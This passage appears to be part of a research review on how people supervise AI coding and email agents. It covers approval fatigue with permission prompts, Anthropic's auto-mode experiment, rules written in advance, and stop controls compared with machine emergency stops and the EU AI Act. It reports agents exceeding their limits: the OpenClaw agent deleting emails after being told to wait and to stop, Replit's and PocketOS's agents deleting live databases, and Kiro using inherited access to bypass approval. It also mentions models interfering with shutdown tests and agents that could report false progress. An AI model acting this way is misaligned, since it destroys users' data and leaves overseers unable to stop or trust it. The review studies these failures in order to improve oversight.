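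*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same people over time, which avoids confusing changes in people's behavior with changes in who stays. It studied people who review code that AI agents submit to public software projects. A reviewer can approve a submission, ask for changes or just comment. The study compared the earlier and later reviews of each of 400 people who had reviewed at least ten submissions by agents, 11,429 reviews in all.

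The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Slightly over half of the reviewers approved more often in their later reviews, while 28% approved less often. Comments on specific lines of code also fell, from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest.

Reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient in general. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' code rose. Agents' submissions stayed about the same size, so smaller changes don't explain the rise.

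Yu and colleagues think the pattern fits habituation better than earned trust. In their view, reviewers who had learned to trust agents would approve more but inspect just as closely, whereas these reviewers commented less. However, comments measure the problems that reviewers raise, not how closely they inspect the code. If the agents' code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even among reviewers who read every line.

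The researchers had no direct measure of the code's quality and say they can't establish the cause. Approvals were much more closely related to a reviewer's experience than to the date, which is some evidence that better agents aren't the whole explanation. But experienced reviewers might also have learned which tasks to give an agent, and so had better code to review.

This study is about finished code, which people can read at their own pace. Permission prompts in Claude Code interrupt work in progress, usually for approval of a single command, and people seem to treat them quite differently from finished code.

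### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people clicking "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. It reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove fatigue. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9% of them. Judging whether 97% is too high requires knowing how many of the approved commands users should have refused.

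Anthropic's other evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are evidently willing to say no. But unlike refusing a command, rejecting a plan means continuing to plan and telling the agent what to change, so many of these rejections are more like an editor's comments on a draft. A plan also covers the whole task, so users can disagree with it in many more ways than with a command to run the tests.

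People may also approve commands because they can't tell what the commands will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents' access to files, found that user review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of these, the user had let actions go ahead without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). A prompt to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine, but the script could contain anything, so even a well-rested developer who read the prompt carefully would have trouble telling what the script would do.

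The remedy depends on whether people are tired of prompts or don't understand them. Fewer prompts should help with fatigue, but people who don't understand the prompts need better descriptions of the commands. The two problems could also reinforce each other, since people have little reason to study a prompt that lacks the information they need to decide.

Many users have reduced how often they are asked for approval. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed almost anything, such as any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users had not turned off. If they mostly turned off prompts for harmless commands, the commands that still triggered prompts should deserve more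 scrutiny than the average command.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review an agent's approval requests carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. That figure would include someone who did so only for requests to read files. More worryingly, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without a close look more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the risks evidently isn't enough to make people careful, although the difference may arise because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests.

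For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and how much time they had. The researchers warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. If a tool treated a tired developer's approvals as a preference for fewer prompts, it might stop asking her about the commands she had failed to check.

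### One dangerous command

The most direct test of whether people read these prompts is an experiment Anthropic reported in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment set up for the experiment rather than on their own projects. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not what the evaluation was about.

Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

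Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic check used in auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
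| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added very little to the check. Requiring both the testers and the check to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% with the check alone to 89.6%. The testers tended to miss the same commands as the check. They refused about 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of those it let through, perhaps because the latter looked less alarming.

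Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check's refusal rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one dangerous prompt, so the apparent approval fatigue comes from comparing people who saw it early with people who saw it late, and the test didn't track how any one person's refusals changed. The comparison is fair if the vendor chose the moment at random, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did. If the dangerous prompt always appeared after 20 minutes, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts by then would be the fastest, and they might have approved the command just as readily at the start. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of testers in each group, which makes it hard to tell how precise the 5% is.

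Some testers may have recognised that the command would delete everything on the machine and approved it anyway, because the machine belonged to a research vendor and the loss would not harm them. They might have been much more careful with their own files. But they also knew that somebody was evaluating their work, which would tend to make people more careful than usual.

Even if half of the 910 testers who approved the command had spotted the danger and didn't care, counting them as refusals would raise the testers' refusal rate only to 57%, still far below the automatic check's 89%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people clicking through prompts catch fewer obvious dangers than the automatic check does, but weak evidence that developers catch exactly 13.6% on their own projects.

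Comparing how much the testers and the check block also leaves out false alarms. A tester who refused every command would have scored 100% but got no work done. In an earlier account, Anthropic reported that a previous version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands.

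Some of those 52 cases were found because an employee refused the action, so people sometimes catch the agent overstepping in real work. In the same account, Anthropic says that for someone who reviews every action carefully, the automatic check is "arguably a regression". The August experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured typical testers, not the most careful ones.

Anthropic adds some evidence from real sessions. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, an AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Some probably prefer manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the manual approval figure even if they reviewed the prompts well.

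Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default, and it promotes the mode as a way to leave its models running for hours. Readers might therefore reasonably want more detail about the method than the announcement gives. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests to click "OK" won't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

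### Rules written in advance

If people get careless when an agent keeps asking for approval, it might help to let them decide beforehand. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of emails, calendar entries and travel plans. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which the task required 11. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, it tried to read the user's bank transactions, buy a $25 airport lounge pass and post publicly that the user was travelling.

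One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Some routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

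| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model referred some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Wrote rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Yan estimates that the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1), after adjusting for the particular actions and their order. The difference from the second group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer reliable after correcting for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts by about 40%, but people didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time they spent writing the rules.

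The rules themselves did little harm because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decisions to them. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 by hand, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is much less clear why people who had written rules approved so much more when the assistant asked. This may be partly because stricter people chose "never", which left more lenient people answering the prompts. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overreach in total, since the total includes everything the "never" rules blocked.

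Yan's questionnaire doesn't support the explanation that writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. That explanation would resemble the worry that having a stop control makes people less careful. People in all three groups felt highly in control, with no reliable difference between them. The least protected group felt about as much in control as the others, which is a reason not to judge a control by how much control people feel they have.

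Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. The assistant's phone call to the airport to confirm the flight counted as overreach, but 88% of the people asked to approve every action allowed it, and many would probably be glad of the help. No real money or messages were involved either. Still, people sometimes went against their stated wishes. Yan had asked them beforehand about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later got a prompt because of an "ask" rule, and they approved the action in 24 of those cases.

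Yan first assigned people to groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the rules group. This could have distorted the comparison if the later recruits were unusually lenient. It doesn't seem to have mattered much, because the gap between writing rules and approving each action was 25.0 points among the 94 people from the randomised stage. However, only 16 of those 94 people wrote rules.

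Fewer prompts didn't make these people more careful. This isn't strong evidence against approval fatigue, because even the group with the most prompts saw only 18, and a session lasted about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers may have answered several times as many prompts.

The non-programmers in Yan's experiment who were asked to approve every action refused about 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The experiments are too different to compare directly, but Yan's participants had some obvious advantages. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, and their instructions said that their job was to make decisions, as if supervising a new assistant. Anthropic's testers saw a command in the middle of other work. Approval prompts might work considerably better if they were rarer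 and easier to understand.

People also seem to want prompts for some actions more than others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an AI agent for five everyday tasks. When the agent had to email a professor, their wish for it to ask first averaged 4.65 out of 5, and their trust fell to 3.10. Checking which file to submit for a grade had higher stakes but didn't produce the same response, apparently because they could verify the answer. A prompt before sending an email gives the student a last chance to fix something she can't take back, whereas most prompts in a coding session matter much less.

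### Why an unused stop is a different test

Approval prompts and stop controls fail in different ways, so even if people approve 86% of dangerous commands, it doesn't follow that they would rarely press a stop button in time.

A prompt waits for an answer, so P(acted on in time) in the earlier formula is close to 1, and the developer only has to recognise the danger. To stop a command with the Escape key, she also has to be looking at the right moment, and the command may finish before she understands it.

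On the other hand, a habit of clicking "yes" can't make a stop control fail. All 910 testers who let the dangerous command through had to approve it, whereas a developer with only a stop control lets such a command through by doing nothing.

Approval prompts and an unused stop control also affect attention differently over time. After 50 harmless prompts, people have had 50 chances to learn that approving is safe and quick. Someone who never presses her stop control gets no such practice. She is watching while nothing happens, so the vigilance decrement is a better guide to her attention than approval fatigue. Detection might fall just as far in both cases, but the 17% and 5% from the tester experiment don't show how far it would fall for her.

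Experienced Claude Code users interrupt about one turn in 11, so the Escape key isn't an unused control either. They know that it works and what happens afterwards, unlike an operator who has never pressed the stop button.

The usage data can't show whether having the interrupt key makes people delegate more, because every user has it. The survey by Wu and colleagues suggests that it might. Developers were asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, and more than half of their responses were about limiting agents' actions or making them visible or reversible. This fits the forecasting experiments, in which people accepted an algorithm more readily when they could change its output. But the survey only covers what developers say they would do, and undoing an action is different from stopping it.

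Auto mode brings the developer's job closer to that of someone supervising a machine with a stop control they don't use. She no longer has to answer each prompt. If the check performs as it did in the experiment, it blocks about nine in ten dangerous commands before they run, and she has to catch the rest, which come at unpredictable moments in a session that may last hours. She is then in much the same position as the people in the flight simulation experiments who worked with steady automation and missed most of its failures.

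## Stop controls on AI agents that may not work

A developer who spots a dangerous command in time still needs the agent to stop when told to. In February 2026, an AI safety researcher at Meta told her agent to stop, and it did not.

### The deleted emails

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. She ran it on a Mac mini and could message it from her phone. She had let it manage a test inbox for weeks, and according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, it had gained her trust on small tasks.

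Yue then gave the agent her real inbox. In her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. She blamed compaction, in which an agent condenses the record of a long session so the AI model can keep going. She said the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and her instruction to wait was lost.

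This explanation is plausible but may be incomplete. Yue had already deleted the instructions to "be proactive" that she could find, and she hadn't fully worked out the cause, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Yue's screenshot shows four messages sent within about three minutes. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She then wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and finally "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands. One of them, which it labelled a "nuclear option", was to trash every email older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. She ran to the Mac mini and ended the program there.

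*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026), a study of how AI agents fail their users, says the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails by then. But the command in the screenshot moved emails to the trash, where people can usually recover them for a while, so the permanent loss may have been smaller.

Yue may have had a working stop control without knowing it. PC Gamer (2026) quotes another user who told her that sending only "stop" would have aborted whatever the agent was doing, although she might have needed to repeat it if several tasks were queued. Two of her messages contained the word, but both included other words too.

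OpenClaw (2026) soon released a test version that recognised more stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". At least two of Yue's four messages should work in that version. The program still treats a message as a stop command only if the whole message is a recognised phrase.

OpenClaw's main attraction is that people can talk to it in ordinary English. Someone used to doing that has no obvious reason to expect "stop" to work when "stop don't do anything" doesn't. PC Gamer's writer still found it strange that the user hadn't tried "stop" alone, and wondered whether the incident was real.

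It is also unclear why the agent didn't obey the longer messages. The model may have read them and carried on, or the program may have held them in a queue until the model finished what it was doing. Either way, Yue would have seen the same thing on her phone. A more obedient model would fix the first problem, but the second requires a program that delivers messages sooner.

Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the agent had handled the test inbox well for weeks. People in the flight simulation experiments came to rely on steady automation in a similar way. Yue doesn't say she took the risk because she expected to be able to stop the agent, so her case isn't evidence that a stop control makes people careless.

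Her instruction to wait is more likely to have had that effect. She was probably more willing to hand over her real inbox because she expected the agent to ask first. If so, this safeguard led her to delegate more, as overrides did in the forecasting experiments. Unlike those overrides, it disappeared while the agent was working.

The test inbox was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so the weeks of practice didn't test it. Yue also doesn't mention ever trying to stop the agent partway through a task.

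### A request or a barrier

Yue's instruction to wait was supposed to work like an approval prompt, but it was only text that the model was meant to follow. Wang and colleagues describe such a prohibition as "a request the agent weighs against others". With a real approval prompt, the program that executes the model's commands holds each one until the person answers, whether or not the model retains or follows the instruction to wait.

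*The Law of Stop* similarly distinguishes three things that determine whether anyone can halt a system: what the model produces, what the program is permitted to do, and who controls those permissions. Yue's messages could at best have changed what the model produced. If she had given the agent permission to read her email but not delete it, she would have lost no messages even if it forgot all her instructions. If she had been able to revoke its access to her email account from her phone, she could have stopped it without its cooperation.

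Permission rules can also fail to stop an agent. In December 2025, Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Changes to live systems normally needed approval from two people, but Wang and colleagues report that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass this rule. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

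A barrier also has to identify the actions it is supposed to block. Yan, who ran the experiment on permission rules described earlier, also built a program that checks each of an agent's actions against the user's rules before passing it to the agent's tools. The program relies on an AI model to identify which tools can delete things, spend money or send messages, based on each tool's name and description.

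Yan tested it on 100 unfamiliar tools, some deliberately ambiguous. The model's labels matched those of human reviewers 90% of the time for a tool's main action and 69% of the time for its full set of actions. When the model's confidence is low, the program prompts the user. But if the model labels a dangerous tool as harmless with high confidence, the tool may get past a rule meant to block it. A program like this wouldn't have lost Yue's rule during compaction, though it might have been wrong about which commands the rule covered.

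### Limiting, stopping and reversing

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two public databases into 12 kinds of failure. Three of these are a person's inability to limit an agent's actions in advance, to stop it while it acts, and to reverse what it has done.

They found 81 incidents in which users had too little control to pause, redirect or constrain the system. In July 2025, for example, a company founder had told the coding agent made by Replit not to change anything, and it deleted his company's live database. In 42 incidents, somebody tried to stop the system or hand over to a human and failed. In another 42, nobody could properly undo the damage or correct the result. An agent made by Google, asked to clear one project's temporary files, deleted an entire section of the user's drive with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. (Some incidents appear in more than one of these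 groups.)

These numbers don't show how common each failure is, because they cover only publicised incidents. The incidents also involve a wide range of systems. In 25 of the 42 failed attempts to intervene, the person was involved at every step, as when users of the companion chatbot Replika rejected its sexual advances but it continued. Such cases are little help in understanding how people supervise an agent that works alone for an hour.

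People who did regain control generally did so by acting outside the conversation with the system. While a man in Germany was away, his Alexa speaker played loud music at 2 am and he couldn't stop it from his phone. His neighbours called the police, who went in and unplugged it. Yue also gave the agent orders from her phone but could end the program only at her computer. A supervisor in her position may notice a problem immediately but still lose minutes getting to the control that works.

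Wang and colleagues argue that users need more options between letting an agent run freely and shutting it down. Figma, which makes design software, had to disable a whole feature when its AI tool kept imitating Apple's weather app. Herrmann similarly argues for temporary interventions. If a user could block deletions for ten minutes while the agent kept sorting, she might act on a vague suspicion that she wouldn't think justified stopping the agent entirely.

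A stop control also needs to be better when the agent's actions can't be reversed. If an agent can only move emails to the trash, a user who stops it three minutes late has to spend some time restoring them, but if it can delete them permanently, the same delay could lose them for good. A limit set beforehand would then be much more useful than a faster stop. Wang and colleagues note that an undo function can't simply be added afterwards, because it works only if the agent left intact whatever the recovery depends on. A backup is therefore poor protection if the agent can delete it too.

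### Ways a stop can fail

A stop control on an AI agent can fail in more ways than a stop button on a conveyor belt can. The table groups the main failures by the steps in the earlier formula.

| Step | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The user learns of the problem too late | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, was tidying a desktop, and its user couldn't see that a folder with about 15 years of family photos was going |
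| Acting in time | The agent finishes before anyone can react | A coding agent deleted the live database of the company PocketOS, and its backups, in about nine seconds |
| Control works | The program doesn't recognise the command | Yue's messages contained more than the word "stop" |
| Control works | The model doesn't follow the instruction | Replit's agent changed a live system during a freeze |
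| Control works | Other tasks or copies keep running | An OpenClaw user may have to repeat "stop" if several tasks are queued |
| Control works | Effects continue after the agent stops | A telecom company's agent had already sent technicians out by mistake |

Better stop controls would address only some of these failures. In the PocketOS case, even a perfectly reliable stop button would not have helped anyone who needed ten seconds to read the screen, because they would have pressed it too late.

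Among the incidents in which the agent worked largely by itself, Wang and colleagues found 54 with no real opportunity to intervene in time and 17 in which an attempt to intervene failed. They warn against drawing conclusions from differences between such counts, and journalists may be more interested in fast failures, such as a database deleted in seconds. But if the pattern holds more widely, many people supervising agents will never have a chance to find out whether their stop control works.

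A developer may run several agents at once, and some agents can schedule tasks for later, so stopping the agent on the screen may not stop everything. A person with one machine and one button doesn't have this problem. To be sure that everything has stopped, the developer would need a list of what is running or a control that stops all of it.

Stopped work may also start again. OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) announces that some interrupted tasks now resume after a restart, which is convenient if the computer lost power during a long job. The announcement doesn't make clear whether this includes tasks the user stopped on purpose. That matters to anyone who restarts the program to get rid of a runaway task.

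In tests, some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, according to *The Law of Stop*. The paper adds that a system can manipulate the evidence a person would use to decide whether to stop it. If an agent reported false progress, its user would be less likely to notice a problem, and the quality of the stop control would hardly matter.

### Emergency stops on machines

Factories have used emergency stops for much longer, and engineers have fairly strict expectations of them. Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023), a guide for industrial machine builders, explains that a single manual action, such as pressing a button or pulling a cable, should trigger the stop. The button should be red on a yellow background and within easy reach of the operator, and no other machine function should be able to override the stop. The button stays engaged until someone resets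 it by hand, and restarting the machine then takes another deliberate command.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation similarly requires the emergency stop to be available at all times, whatever mode the machine is in, and to stop any connected equipment that could be dangerous. Losing power or the network connection must not prevent the machine from stopping once somebody has given the command.

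Yue's stop control fell short of most of this. She had to know an exact word and type it on a phone while her emails disappeared, and she might have had to type it again for each queued task. When she sent the wrong words, nothing showed her that she had failed to use the control. A large red "stop everything" button in the app, handled by the program rather than the model, would have removed the need for exact wording, as long as her phone's signal reached the computer.

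Maintenance staff should also press the emergency stop regularly to check that it stops the machine. A safety manager quoted in Control Design recommends testing more often where the risk is higher, but warns that sudden stops put stress on the equipment. MiR's *Emergency stop*, from a manual for mobile robots, cautions that a button may fail in an emergency if people have used it too many times. Users should therefore press it only in emergencies, but also check that it works.

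Testing a stop control on an AI agent should be easier than testing a mechanical one, because it has no parts that wear out. A user could give the agent a harmless job, such as renaming a few hundred dummy files, and try to stop it from her phone. In a few minutes, she would learn whether her usual way of saying "stop" works, how quickly it takes effect and what state it leaves the files in.

The comparison with machines is limited because an agent's effects on email accounts, databases and other people remain after it stops. Cutting the power to a saw, by contrast, removes most of the danger, since the harm comes from the moving blade. The Machinery Regulation doesn't require an emergency stop where one wouldn't reduce the risk, for instance because it wouldn't stop the machine any sooner. By that logic, designers of an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds should concentrate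 on limiting its permissions.

The regulation also treats emergency stops as a backup to other protective measures, not a substitute for them. Uber went against the spirit of this rule by relying on its test car's operator to brake while the car's own system did not. Giving an agent full access to an inbox because its owner can always tell it to stop would repeat the mistake on a smaller scale.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

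Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The relevant paragraph, reproduced by the German data protection consultancy DATUREX, requires that overseers be able to interrupt such a system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on what these systems produce.

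The wording hasn't changed since the EU adopted the Act, according to an online edition of *Article 14*. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment this summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, they apply from 2 August 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the same dates.

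These duties probably wouldn't have helped Yue even if they had already applied, because sorting one's own email isn't among the fields listed as high-risk. The paragraph also doesn't specify how reliable the stop must be, how fast it must work, or whether anybody has to test it. OpenClaw's one-word command could arguably count as a "similar procedure", although it didn't help a professional safety researcher when she needed it. The Machinery Regulation is much more specific about emergency stops, perhaps because engineers have had decades to learn how they fail.

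Article 14 lists the stop button and over-reliance together but treats them as separate matters. If having a stop button makes people delegate more or watch less, providing one could make over-reliance harder to prevent. The evidence doesn't establish that this happens, so it would be unfair to call the separate treatment a mistake. A company preparing for 2027 might still want to test overseers' attention with the button in place.

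Warning people about over-reliance may not help much either, since knowing about past incidents didn't seem to make developers more careful with coding agents. Under the Machinery Regulation, designers should avoid giving operators monitoring work that requires long periods of concentration. That seems more promising than giving operators such work and warning them that people do it poorly.

### Do users know how reliable their stop is?

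No published study seems to have asked people how likely their agent's stop control is to work and compared their answers with how often it does. The closest evidence is Yan's finding that how in control people felt was a poor guide to how well protected they were, but Yan's questions weren't about stopping an agent.

Yue's case is suggestive, but it is only one anecdote. She works on AI safety, had used the agent for weeks, and apparently either didn't know the right word or didn't think of it under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported in March that her post had close to 10 million views, so more OpenClaw users probably know the word now. They may not know that they must send it alone, or what happens to other tasks in the queue.

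In a fairly simple study, researchers could ask regular users of an agent what would happen if they tried to stop it in various situations, such as from a phone, during a long command or with three tasks running. The users would then try it with dummy data. If the researchers also recorded how much work each user normally delegates, they could see whether people who overestimate their stop control delegate more. To find out whether overestimating the control causes the extra delegation, they would have to tell some users how reliable the control actually is and see whether their behaviour changed.

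The same test could show how people supervise an agent after a stop fails. The experiments on withdrawn choice did not answer this question, and Yue's account describes only the incident itself.

If a stop control fails at random, users need many tests to learn how reliable it is, and few people will run even 30. After 30 successful stops in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, because a control that fails one time in ten would pass 30 tests in a row about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04).

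Many software failures are repeatable. If the program doesn't recognise "stop don't do anything" once, it never will, so one attempt on the test inbox could have shown Yue that she needed a different command. But a stop that works on a small task may not work on a large one or on several at once, and an update can change which commands the program recognises. A single test is therefore strong evidence about the situation and version tested, but much weaker evidence about others.
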